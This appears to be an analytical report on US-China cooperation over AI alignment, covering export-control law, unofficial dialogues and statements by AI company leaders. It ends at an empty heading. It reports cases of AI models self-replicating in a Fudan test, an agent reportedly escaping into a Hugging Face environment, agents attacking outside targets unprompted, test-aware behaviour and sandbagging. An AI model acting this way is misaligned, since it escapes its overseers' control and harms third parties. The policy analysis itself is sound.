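Briefings before a trip take an hour or two and teach people to recognise the standard tricks. They work best when they focus on behaviour, such as how to respond to an unexpected job offer, a paid request for a short report, or a stranger who knows a surprising amount about the traveller's work. A briefing that treats Chinese people as the danger will offend Chinese-born colleagues and may lead some of the best-qualified participants to stay at home. If an intelligence agency debriefs American scientists after a trip, their Chinese counterparts are right to be wary of them.

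Meeting in a third country such as Singapore or Switzerland keeps visitors out of both sides' offices. It may also reassure Chinese researchers who are afraid to travel to the United States and Americans who are afraid of arrest in China. But any intelligence service can watch a hotel in Geneva, and nobody there will see a lab's lax habits the way Hecker did. Participants can protect their devices by bringing a new laptop with nothing on it, but then they can't run a demonstration that needs the company's systems.

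Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing joint tools in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw, which makes a backdoor harder to hide. This is expensive, and it lets people who want to cheat the tool study how it works. For inspections, the same researchers point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors whose resolution was capped. An AI version might be a program that shows an inspector only how much computing a training run used. Someone would have to build it, and both governments would have to trust it.

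The strictest precaution is to send only people who know no secrets. Los Alamos did something similar by hosting foreign physicists at research facilities outside its classified areas. Its accelerator had about 1,000 outside users a year, and by the late 1980s some of them were Chinese. AI companies would find this separation harder, because their alignment researchers often test unreleased models. A company could keep those researchers at home and send a former employee or a university collaborator, but that person may not know why a monitor failed last month. The company could instead wait until the model is out of date and then let its own engineers talk freely. Most of the secrets would have lost their value by then, but other developers would not have been warned about the failure in the meantime.

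## What export-control and research-security law permits

As of December 2026, American law mostly allows labs to share alignment techniques with Chinese developers. No American rule specifically covers alignment methods. A lab can publish a method without a licence, and can usually explain an unpublished one privately to a Chinese company without one. It would need a licence if the company is on a government blacklist, if the help is for Chinese military intelligence, or if the method overlaps with something already controlled, such as hacking tools.

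### When knowledge counts as an export

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They apply to knowledge as well as goods. *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon's export-control office, defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, including spoken information. Software is an item, so unpublished instructions for training a model probably count as technology, but a remark that a lab takes monitoring seriously doesn't.

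Emailing a training recipe to Beijing is an export, and so is explaining it to a Chinese citizen in California, which lawyers call a deemed export. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Chinese citizens with American green cards don't count as foreign persons, so the rule doesn't affect many of the Chinese-born researchers at American labs. A conversation abroad, such as a meeting in Singapore, can also be an export.

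Most exports don't need a licence. BIS keeps a control list of sensitive items, and anything else subject to the regulations is classed as EAR99. A lab can normally send EAR99 material to China without a licence. Information is on the list if it is "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item, according to the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*. Advice on training a model to refuse harmful requests wouldn't meet that test, but advice on designing an advanced chip could.

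The regulations also exclude most published information. A method legally counts as published when a lab posts it on a public website or presents it at a conference open to the interested public. A lab can also send a draft to a foreign co-author or reviewer if it intends to publish. The exceptions are narrow and mostly concern encryption software and computer files for making guns.

The regulations also exclude the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share and are free to publish. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that the exclusion doesn't depend on whether a journal accepts the work. Companies can use this exclusion, but they lose it for any result they decide to keep proprietary. If a lab's reviewer cuts a paragraph from a paper on monitoring to protect a trade secret, the lab can still publish the rest, but the cut paragraph becomes subject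 to the regulations.

A third exclusion covers work on technical standards. After Washington blacklisted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, some American engineers stopped speaking at standards meetings that Huawei attended, because they weren't sure what they could legally say. BIS responded with an exclusion in 2020 and later widened it. Americans can now share EAR99 technology and software, even with a blacklisted company, to develop a standard that they intend to publish. The exclusion extends to procedures for checking whether a product meets a standard, so it could cover a good deal of work on shared safety tests.

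### Listed companies and forbidden uses

The Commerce Department added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu to its export blacklist, the Entity List, saying that the company's AI research helped modernise China's military. Americans need a licence to send Zhipu anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, even material classed as EAR99, the category for items not on the Commerce Control List. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses these licences.

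The list also includes SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, which the US added in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute added in March 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Shanghai AI Laboratory don't appear to be on it. That could change quickly, since the Trump administration has considered sanctioning the labs accused of distilling American models.

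In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, but it soon suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary is generally covered only if the list names it.

Other rules restrict what Americans do, regardless of what they send. Under *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), Americans need a licence to support work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or to support Chinese military intelligence. Support includes any service or employment that a person knows may benefit either. The exclusion for published information doesn't limit these prohibitions, so an American engineer who knowingly helped a Chinese military intelligence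 unit make its AI agents harder to hijack would need a licence even if every technique came from a public paper.

These restrictions don't mention training AI models. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024) proposed extending them to cover support for a wider range of foreign military and intelligence users, but the text in force in August 2026 didn't include the change.

### Model weights, chips and remote computing

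The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, is the closest Washington has come to a general control on AI models. It created an entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights (trained parameters) of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to JD Supra, exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence. The entry covered the weights themselves and wouldn't have stopped a lab from explaining how it had trained the model to refuse requests.

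Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced its withdrawal, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule, but its text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. A new rule removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

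Under the same rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for American-owned companies. They also need one for any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

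Simple safety tests by Chinese developers need far fewer than 760 chips, but a large programme of automated attacks might exceed the limit, especially if other Chinese customers used the same data centre. BIS promises in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to review applications case by case, so officials could approve computing for safety tests.

BIS can also act without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered the Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and applied to every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models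 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans in time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The controls lasted 18 days. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew them after Anthropic made commitments on security and on working with the government, but he reserved the right to bring them back.

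The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely wasn't an export if nobody received the underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code. But an engineer who explains a training recipe does reveal technology, so BIS would have a stronger case for a letter to a lab about an unpublished alignment method.

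### Three cases

An American lab needs no licence to post a paper explaining how it trained a model not to tamper with its own shutdown script, even though engineers at Zhipu can read the paper like anyone else. The lab could also send the draft to a co-author at Tsinghua University before posting it.

Now suppose one of the lab's engineers explains an unpublished recipe to a Moonshot researcher at a closed meeting in Singapore. The recipe probably counts as technology under the regulations, and it isn't excluded, because the lab has kept it secret and the meeting isn't open to the public. But it isn't on the control list, and Moonshot doesn't appear to be on the Entity List, so the engineer needs no licence unless she knows the recipe is meant for a forbidden use.

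A lab employee who can explain an alignment recipe to one researcher without an export licence needs a licence if someone from Zhipu is also in the meeting. Organisers of closed meetings therefore have to check who employs each participant as well as what is on the agenda. If the recipe comes from fundamental research that the lab intends to publish, she could explain it to both researchers without a licence.

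Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did poorly at refusing sensitive biology questions, so a lab might want to send Zhipu its code for testing such refusals. To send unpublished code privately, the lab would need a licence, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security would probably refuse. The lab could instead post the same code on a public website without a licence, and Zhipu could download it the same day.

The lab can post the code for an ordinary test. But a good biology test may contain questions and model answers that would help someone make a weapon, so the lab would rather show them only to a few trusted testers. The law makes sharing them privately harder than publishing them. The lab could use the exclusion for standards if it was really helping to write a public standard, or it could apply for a licence and explain why the test makes Americans safer.

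Sharing tests of a model's hacking ability can be restricted even when the recipient isn't on the Entity List. The export control list includes software for delivering or controlling "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences. A test that only asks a model questions about hacking wouldn't be covered, but one that comes with working attack tools might be.

The table applies the same reasoning to each level of sharing. An entry of "Usually none" assumes that the material isn't on the control list, the lab knows of no forbidden use, and BIS hasn't sent the lab a letter.

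| Step | Licence for an unlisted Chinese developer | Licence for Zhipu or another listed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a paper | None | None |
| Releasing a tool to the public | None | None |
| Discussing unpublished methods at a closed meeting | Usually none | Required |
| Sending engineers to teach unpublished methods | Usually none | Required |
| Handing over unpublished code or data | Usually none | Required |
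| Joint research intended for publication | Usually none | None for the results, but required for unpublished material the lab brings to the project |

An American lab could therefore legally cooperate with DeepSeek or Moonshot at every level today, if it chose its material carefully. Many lawyers would still advise against the higher levels of cooperation, because a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and the rules can change suddenly, as the June letter showed.

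### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to restrict the research itself. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would ban trade in AI technology with China and stop Americans from doing AI research with Chinese organisations, including joint safety research. The bill has not become law.

The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with institutions linked to China and other rivals. The House included it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final law that December. It would have affected universities most, because they depend on federal grants and their researchers already write papers with Chinese colleagues. A company like Anthropic could more easily have done without federal grants.

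A third proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS clear authority over remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown described it as still pending in June 2026. It mainly targets rented computing power and would have little effect on a conversation about alignment.

### Britain and the European Union

British and EU export controls also depend on lists of sensitive goods and technology, and both exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Neither list has an entry for alignment methods. Neither system has a general equivalent of the deemed export, so a Google DeepMind engineer in London can usually explain an unlisted method to a Chinese visitor without a licence. Both do restrict help with weapons of mass destruction.

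Britain's National Security and Investment Act also lets ministers block company takeovers and the sale or licensing of sensitive technology. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. A British lab could face the same kind of review if it licensed a safety tool to a Chinese developer, but would not if it published a paper.

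### China's own limits

Chinese researchers need their own government's permission for some exchanges. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies can't export without a licence, and in 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including the personalised recommendation systems that made TikTok successful. Technical cooperation and services can count as exports, so even unpaid advice may require permission.

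The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 could cover much of what a Western lab would want to learn. A Moonshot engineer might then need a licence to explain how the company removed hacking skills from K3.1 Pro. How much the proposal would restrict safety work depends on its final wording and on how officials treat material that companies have already published.

China has separate rules for data. Companies must pass a security assessment before sending abroad "important data" or personal information about very large numbers of people. Under rules from March 2024, data from academic cooperation is exempt if it contains neither. A Chinese lab could therefore share the results of a biology test fairly easily, but would find it much harder to send real users' conversations with its chatbot.

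Chinese authorities have also advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States, and The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company was holding their passports. A Western lab could meet Chinese engineers by video instead, but Chinese export rules would still apply to anything those engineers said.

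## What unofficial dialogues have proposed and exchanged

There is no public record of a Western lab teaching a Chinese developer an unpublished alignment method at an unofficial meeting. The known results of these meetings are joint statements, a glossary and many proposals. But participants keep most discussions off the record, so someone may have shared a useful technique without outsiders knowing.

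### The scientists' meetings

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together senior Western and Chinese computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Their organiser is the Safe AI Forum, which *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes as a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI. The table draws on the hosts and signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

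| Meeting | Hosts or partners | Model developers whose staff signed | Main technical proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Bengio, Yao and two other scientists | None | Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Zhipu, ByteDance | Test models against five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Anthropic, Zhipu | Develop ways to verify safety claims |
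| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Anthropic, StepFun | Test and monitor models for deception |

Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba signed any of the four statements. The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but no statement from it seems to be public.

The Beijing statement is mostly about what AI systems should never do. Silicon UK quotes its rule that a system should not copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A developer can't do much with that rule until someone turns it into a test, with a task, tools and a way to decide whether the model has broken it.

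Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University reported a self-replication test in December 2024, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave models software for running commands on a computer, told them to replicate, and counted a trial as a success if a separate copy was running at the end. A Llama model from Meta succeeded in half of the trials and a Qwen model from Alibaba in 90 percent. The models didn't have to break into anything, so the task was much easier than escaping from a guarded server. Pan's group said it followed the methods OpenAI and Google used in their own evaluations. So this test reached China through published work, though the Beijing meeting may have helped draw attention to the risk. Pan signed the Shanghai statement the following year.

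The Ditchley and Beijing statements both asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. No leading developer is known to do so. The Beijing statement also proposed programmes for visiting researchers, the closest any of the statements came to proposing that engineers be sent to teach.

The Venice discussion turned to enforcing the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The scientists' statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own governments that their systems won't cross those lines. The scientists also wanted more funding for research on how to check such claims.

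In a simple check, two countries might agree on a test, and an inspector would run it on a developer's model inside a sealed computer that reveals only the score and a digital fingerprint of the weights. The inspector would later confirm that the model serving customers has the same fingerprint. The inspector would never see the weights, but both countries would have to trust the sealed computer, and the developer may have trained the model on the test. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists from several countries to work out together what to test and how to check it without exposing weights or trade secrets.

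Open-weight models don't need these verification methods, because anyone can download the models and run the test. So for now, verification research would help Beijing check American models more than it would help Washington check Chinese ones. That could change if Chinese labs start keeping their best models private.

The Shanghai statement lists examples of models undermining their developers' controls. It calls for testing and monitoring before and after release, and for systems that are "safe by design", meaning safe from the start instead of patched afterwards. Nobody knows how to build such a system yet, so safety by design is a research goal, not a technique one side could give the other.

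### Talks among security experts and companies

The best-established talks on AI and national security are between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a Tsinghua University centre, which have held them since October 2019 (Brookings, 2025). Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, has led the American side. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the talks, and the teams met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

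China Daily reported that Kahl called a shared glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024, one of the key outcomes. The glossary is useful because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises more work on AI *anquan* may mean loss of control, hacking or what a chatbot says about the Party. But nobody can learn from a glossary how to train or test a model.

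Western lab staff were more directly involved in two closed meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times reported the following January that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions there. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings, and the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them. The newspaper didn't describe any exchange of methods, but it said participants planned further talks on technical ways to align AI systems with each society's laws and values. Preference fine-tuning would be an obvious subject for those talks, and the objection about helping censors would fully apply.

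Scott Singer, who works on China at the Carnegie Endowment and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, convenes Track II dialogues, but their participants, funders and results are hard to find. Concordia AI's forums at the Shanghai conference are easier to follow because they are largely public, which also makes them unsuitable for sharing trade secrets.

Singapore's government runs a similar exchange for scientists. Its second meeting, in May 2026, produced Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which names people from Fudan University and Huawei. After the first meeting, in 2025, the participants published a list of research priorities and pointed out that some safety work, including certain evaluations and verification methods, gives a competitor little advantage. They suggested that rivals could cooperate on this work as aircraft makers do on air safety.

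There are many smaller talks, and NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes an informal network of think tanks and universities. Some of these talks are mainly about trade. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records the eighth round of one such series, held in Beijing with semiconductors on the agenda.

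American export rules have made technical sessions harder to arrange. Since the 2024 Beijing meeting, the US government has added the meeting's Chinese co-host and Zhipu to the Entity List.

### What the latest proposals would share

*America and China Can Make AI Safer*, by Christina Knight and Scott Singer, proposes that the two countries discuss safeguards and ways of organising tests. The safeguards would work outside the model, such as content filters and limits on what an agent may do on a computer. The countries would not discuss anything that requires access to a model's inner workings. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could keep the conversation going when relations between Washington and Beijing are bad.

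This division protects secrets well but leaves out much of what would help. Content filters don't protect downloaded copies, and making open-weight models safer requires changing how they are trained, which Knight and Singer would probably put off limits.

Their precedent for cooperation is gene editing. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, an international outcry followed, and China outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and brought its rules closer to Western ones. The case shows that foreign criticism can influence Chinese regulation, but its relevance to AI is limited because Chinese companies weren't profiting from editing babies' genes and Beijing didn't see it as a race.

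Sheehan expects even less agreement. In what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons, and the two share limited information about new threats and how to test for them. He doesn't think either side needs to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a risk, Americans can't take their word for it, but a detailed conversation often reveals whether anyone has thought seriously about the problem. An expert who asks how a lab detects a model that is deliberately underperforming will soon notice if nobody there has tried. Sheehan would also refuse to bargain, for example if Beijing offered to do more on safety in return for looser chip controls.

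At a Brookings event in October 2026, a participant named several subjects for technical exchange, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), including loss of control, models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and sandboxes, sealed computing environments that keep a model from reaching anything outside. These are good choices because neither side has a finished method to give away. But the exchange could still advance AI capabilities, because developers also train agents in sandboxes, and advice on building better sandboxes could improve those agents.

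Xiao (2026), writing from the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings, proposes a joint technical working group in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The group would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, and experience with incidents. Scientists would meet online or in third countries so that taking part wouldn't make it harder for them to travel later.

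Xiao considers the main obstacles political and faults both governments. Washington asks for talks on shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing hasn't publicly set out what it wants from the talks. Xiao would like both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. The request is small, but an American official who followed Sheehan's advice would have to decide whether agreeing to it already counted as a bargain.

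In one of Xiao's examples of cooperation, an OpenAI agent being tested reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, and an open model made by Z.ai helped contain it. This required no dialogue because Z.ai had already made the model available to everyone.

Other experts would start smaller. At the same Brookings event, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, proposed "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical best practices without negotiations and keeping export controls and open-source policy off the agenda. Excluding open-source policy would avoid a quarrel, but that policy largely determines whether a shared safeguard survives once people download the model.

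Goldstein and Salib (2025) go much further in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They propose merging a top lab from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the new lab enough money and computing power to stay ahead of everyone else. They fear that a country losing the AI race might attack before its rival became unbeatable. They argue that disarmament won't work because both countries would have to give up the civilian benefits of AI too. The leader could give the laggard a copy of its finished model at almost no cost, but the laggard would suspect the leader of keeping a better one.

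The same suspicion would probably persist after the merger, because researchers would take what they learned back to national projects, and either government could secretly add its own improvements to the joint lab's methods. Goldstein and Salib also want the two countries to split the computing power for running models roughly equally, which is incompatible with American chip controls.

Their plan is particularly awkward for alignment. The joint lab would build one base model, then fine-tune an American and a Chinese version to suit each country's politics and values. Developers teach a model most of its refusals during fine-tuning, so the two countries would develop the model's capabilities together but might do much of the safety work separately.

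### Do the talks change anything?

Some ideas from unofficial talks appear later in official ones. The Venice statement called for incident reporting in September 2024. Xiao proposed emergency contact points on 3 September 2026, and less than three weeks later the two governments were exploring a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). But officials could easily have thought of such a system themselves, since Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in 1963.

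It is also unclear whether unofficial talks contributed to the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts had discussed AI and nuclear command in such talks before then, but the United States had already adopted the rule for itself in 2022. At most, the talks may have helped persuade Beijing.

Companies' actions after signing statements are better evidence, and Zhipu's record is discouraging. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement that September. In June 2026 the company still hadn't published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

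Shanghai AI Laboratory is a more hopeful case. One of its researchers, Lu Chaochao, signed the Venice statement. In July 2025, the laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting and published its risk framework with Concordia AI. The dialogues may well have contributed to the framework, although the laboratory could have written much the same document from public Western frameworks alone.

An article in China-US Focus complains that most participants in Track II talks on AI have come from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or people from industry. That describes the Brookings talks better than IDAIS, where computer scientists predominate. But even at IDAIS, few signatories work at companies that train leading models, though Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in both Venice and Shanghai.

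David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings talks, defends them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He argues that unofficial groups can try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability", and that officials don't have time for 100-hour dialogues of their own. His colleague Ryan Hass, who like Edelman is defending his own programme, adds that several meetings may seem to achieve nothing before a sudden advance. He may be right, but a supporter can always describe an unproductive year as preparation, which makes failure hard to recognise.

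Another worry is that Beijing uses the talks to influence Western opinion. Many of the Chinese participants are close to the state. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed three of the IDAIS statements, and two people from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, signed the one in Shanghai. Western scientists want such people to take part because they can pass warnings to Chinese leaders, but they can also bring Beijing's arguments to the West, such as the claim that chip controls make AI less safe. The IDAIS scientists don't appear to have adopted that argument, since none of their four statements calls for an end to export controls.

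## What Western AI companies have said

Leaders of Western AI companies often say they want to cooperate with China on safety. They usually mean talking to Chinese experts or agreeing on common standards. In their best-known statements, none of them offers to give a Chinese developer an unpublished alignment method, which would go much further.

### OpenAI

In June 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke by video to a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. BNN Bloomberg (2023) quotes him as saying that solving alignment "requires the best minds from around the world". He hoped Chinese researchers would make "great contributions", according to TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations*. The Star's *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* reports that he also planned to open-source more of OpenAI's models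 to help with safety. So he was inviting Chinese scientists to work on alignment, but he didn't promise to share any particular method. The academy is now on the US Entity List, so such an invitation would be harder to act on today.

A year later, Altman warned that authoritarian governments would use AI to hold on to power and threaten others, and he called for a US-led coalition to stay ahead of them (Fortune (2024)). OpenAI tightened its block on users in China at about the same time. In February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Altman told Sky News, "We'd like to work with China." The Korea Times' *OpenAI keen 'to work with China', CEO Sam Altman says* notes that he didn't specify what they would work on and didn't know whether the US government would allow it.

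OpenAI's proposals in 2026 have mostly been about standards. On 13 May, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, backed a US-led global body that would include China. It could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane suggested forming it by linking CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes. These institutes could agree on how to test models without companies disclosing how they train them.

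Altman raised the idea of a similar forum with world leaders at the G7 summit in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), and described it in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. The forum would set standards and make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman seems to have meant that members would get to use AI models, but developers don't learn how to build a well-behaved model by using one.

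In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised to push for compatible international standards, including on when development should slow or stop. A shared bar requires every lab to reach the same result but leaves each to work out how, so a Chinese lab could sincerely accept the bar and still not know how to meet it.

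Pachocki's essay also shows why OpenAI might not want to help. He says OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and gives RLHF as an example. He also says GPT-6 Astra is much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and benefits from advances OpenAI had long been working on, but he doesn't describe them. A Chinese lab can't learn these methods from a paper, and OpenAI's proposals for common standards wouldn't require the company to reveal them.

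The same decision can also serve both safety and secrecy. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the model's written reasoning from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid pressure to train the reasoning, which would have made it less useful for monitoring, and a secondary purpose was to prevent distillation. OpenAI has published its rule against training the reasoning, so Chinese labs can copy it, but Pachocki says monitoring a model's reasoning is becoming less reliable as models improve.

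### Anthropic

Anthropic says more plainly than OpenAI that the United States should hold China back. At Davos in January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey (2026), in *Anthropic CEO*).

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that an American lead in AI might help with safety. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. With a large lead, American companies could be more careful and Washington would have more influence over Beijing. Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts "when possible" and thinks it would go best if the United States had a large advantage.

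Anthropic's paper has a section supporting dialogue, but its policy recommendations concern chips, distillation and exports of American AI, and none of them would bring about the talks it supports. Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that Anthropic had called for tougher measures instead of dialogue, which isn't quite fair given that section.

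By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

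American companies' present lead is roughly three to eight months, so to gain a year they need either a longer lead or China's agreement to slow down too. Amodei is trying for both. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wrote an essay asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". According to ABC News, he wrote in the same essay that global pacing "will require cooperation with China".

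Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, summarises the four agreements with Beijing that Amodei considers:

- a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thinks feasible
- testing before release through a global standards body, which would be hard to enforce
- a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, modelled on the American-Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s, which is barely possible
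- a full pause, which is unlikely any time soon

Amodei had already argued for the first of these in January, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and he repeated the point in a July statement about open-weight models, published on Anthropic's website. He wrote that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thought limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons might be possible because it was in China's interest too.

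None of the four agreements would require an American company to teach a Chinese one anything. But a Chinese developer whose model failed a biological test would want to know how to fix it, and Anthropic would then have to decide whether to help. Its argument for a lead gives it little reason to refuse to share a fix that makes the model less dangerous and no more capable.

Amodei's plan depends on the next few years being decisive. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions this, noting that in January 2025 he expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while in a May 2026 paper Anthropic expected it by 2028. If the date keeps moving, Anthropic could spend many years building a lead to prepare for talks that would have been useful earlier. However, the pace of progress in 2026 makes Amodei's urgency easier to defend than it was in January 2025.

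### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an international AI research project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects. If Chinese scientists joined the research project, they would learn methods by working on them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has suggested going that far. Governments would decide whether Chinese scientists could take part, and Hassabis did not offer DeepMind's own methods to Chinese companies.

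Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In January 2024 *The New York Times* reported that the company was debating the laboratory's future and had barred it from working on some sensitive subjects, such as facial recognition. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded that controls were critical but "engagement is vital". A few months later Mustafa Suleyman, head of its consumer AI division, told the Aspen Ideas Festival that treating AI as a new cold war would turn it into one.

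When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended open-weight models in July 2024, he argued that closing them wouldn't keep them from China, whose spies could steal them, and would only put America and its allies at a disadvantage. His argument was about whole models, and it applies even more strongly to a method that can be described in a few pages. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened up.

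Some leaders at these companies have also supported slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Amodei's call in September, according to Parekh. But supporting a slowdown among American companies does not imply supporting any particular arrangement with China.

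### Closed products and free safety tools

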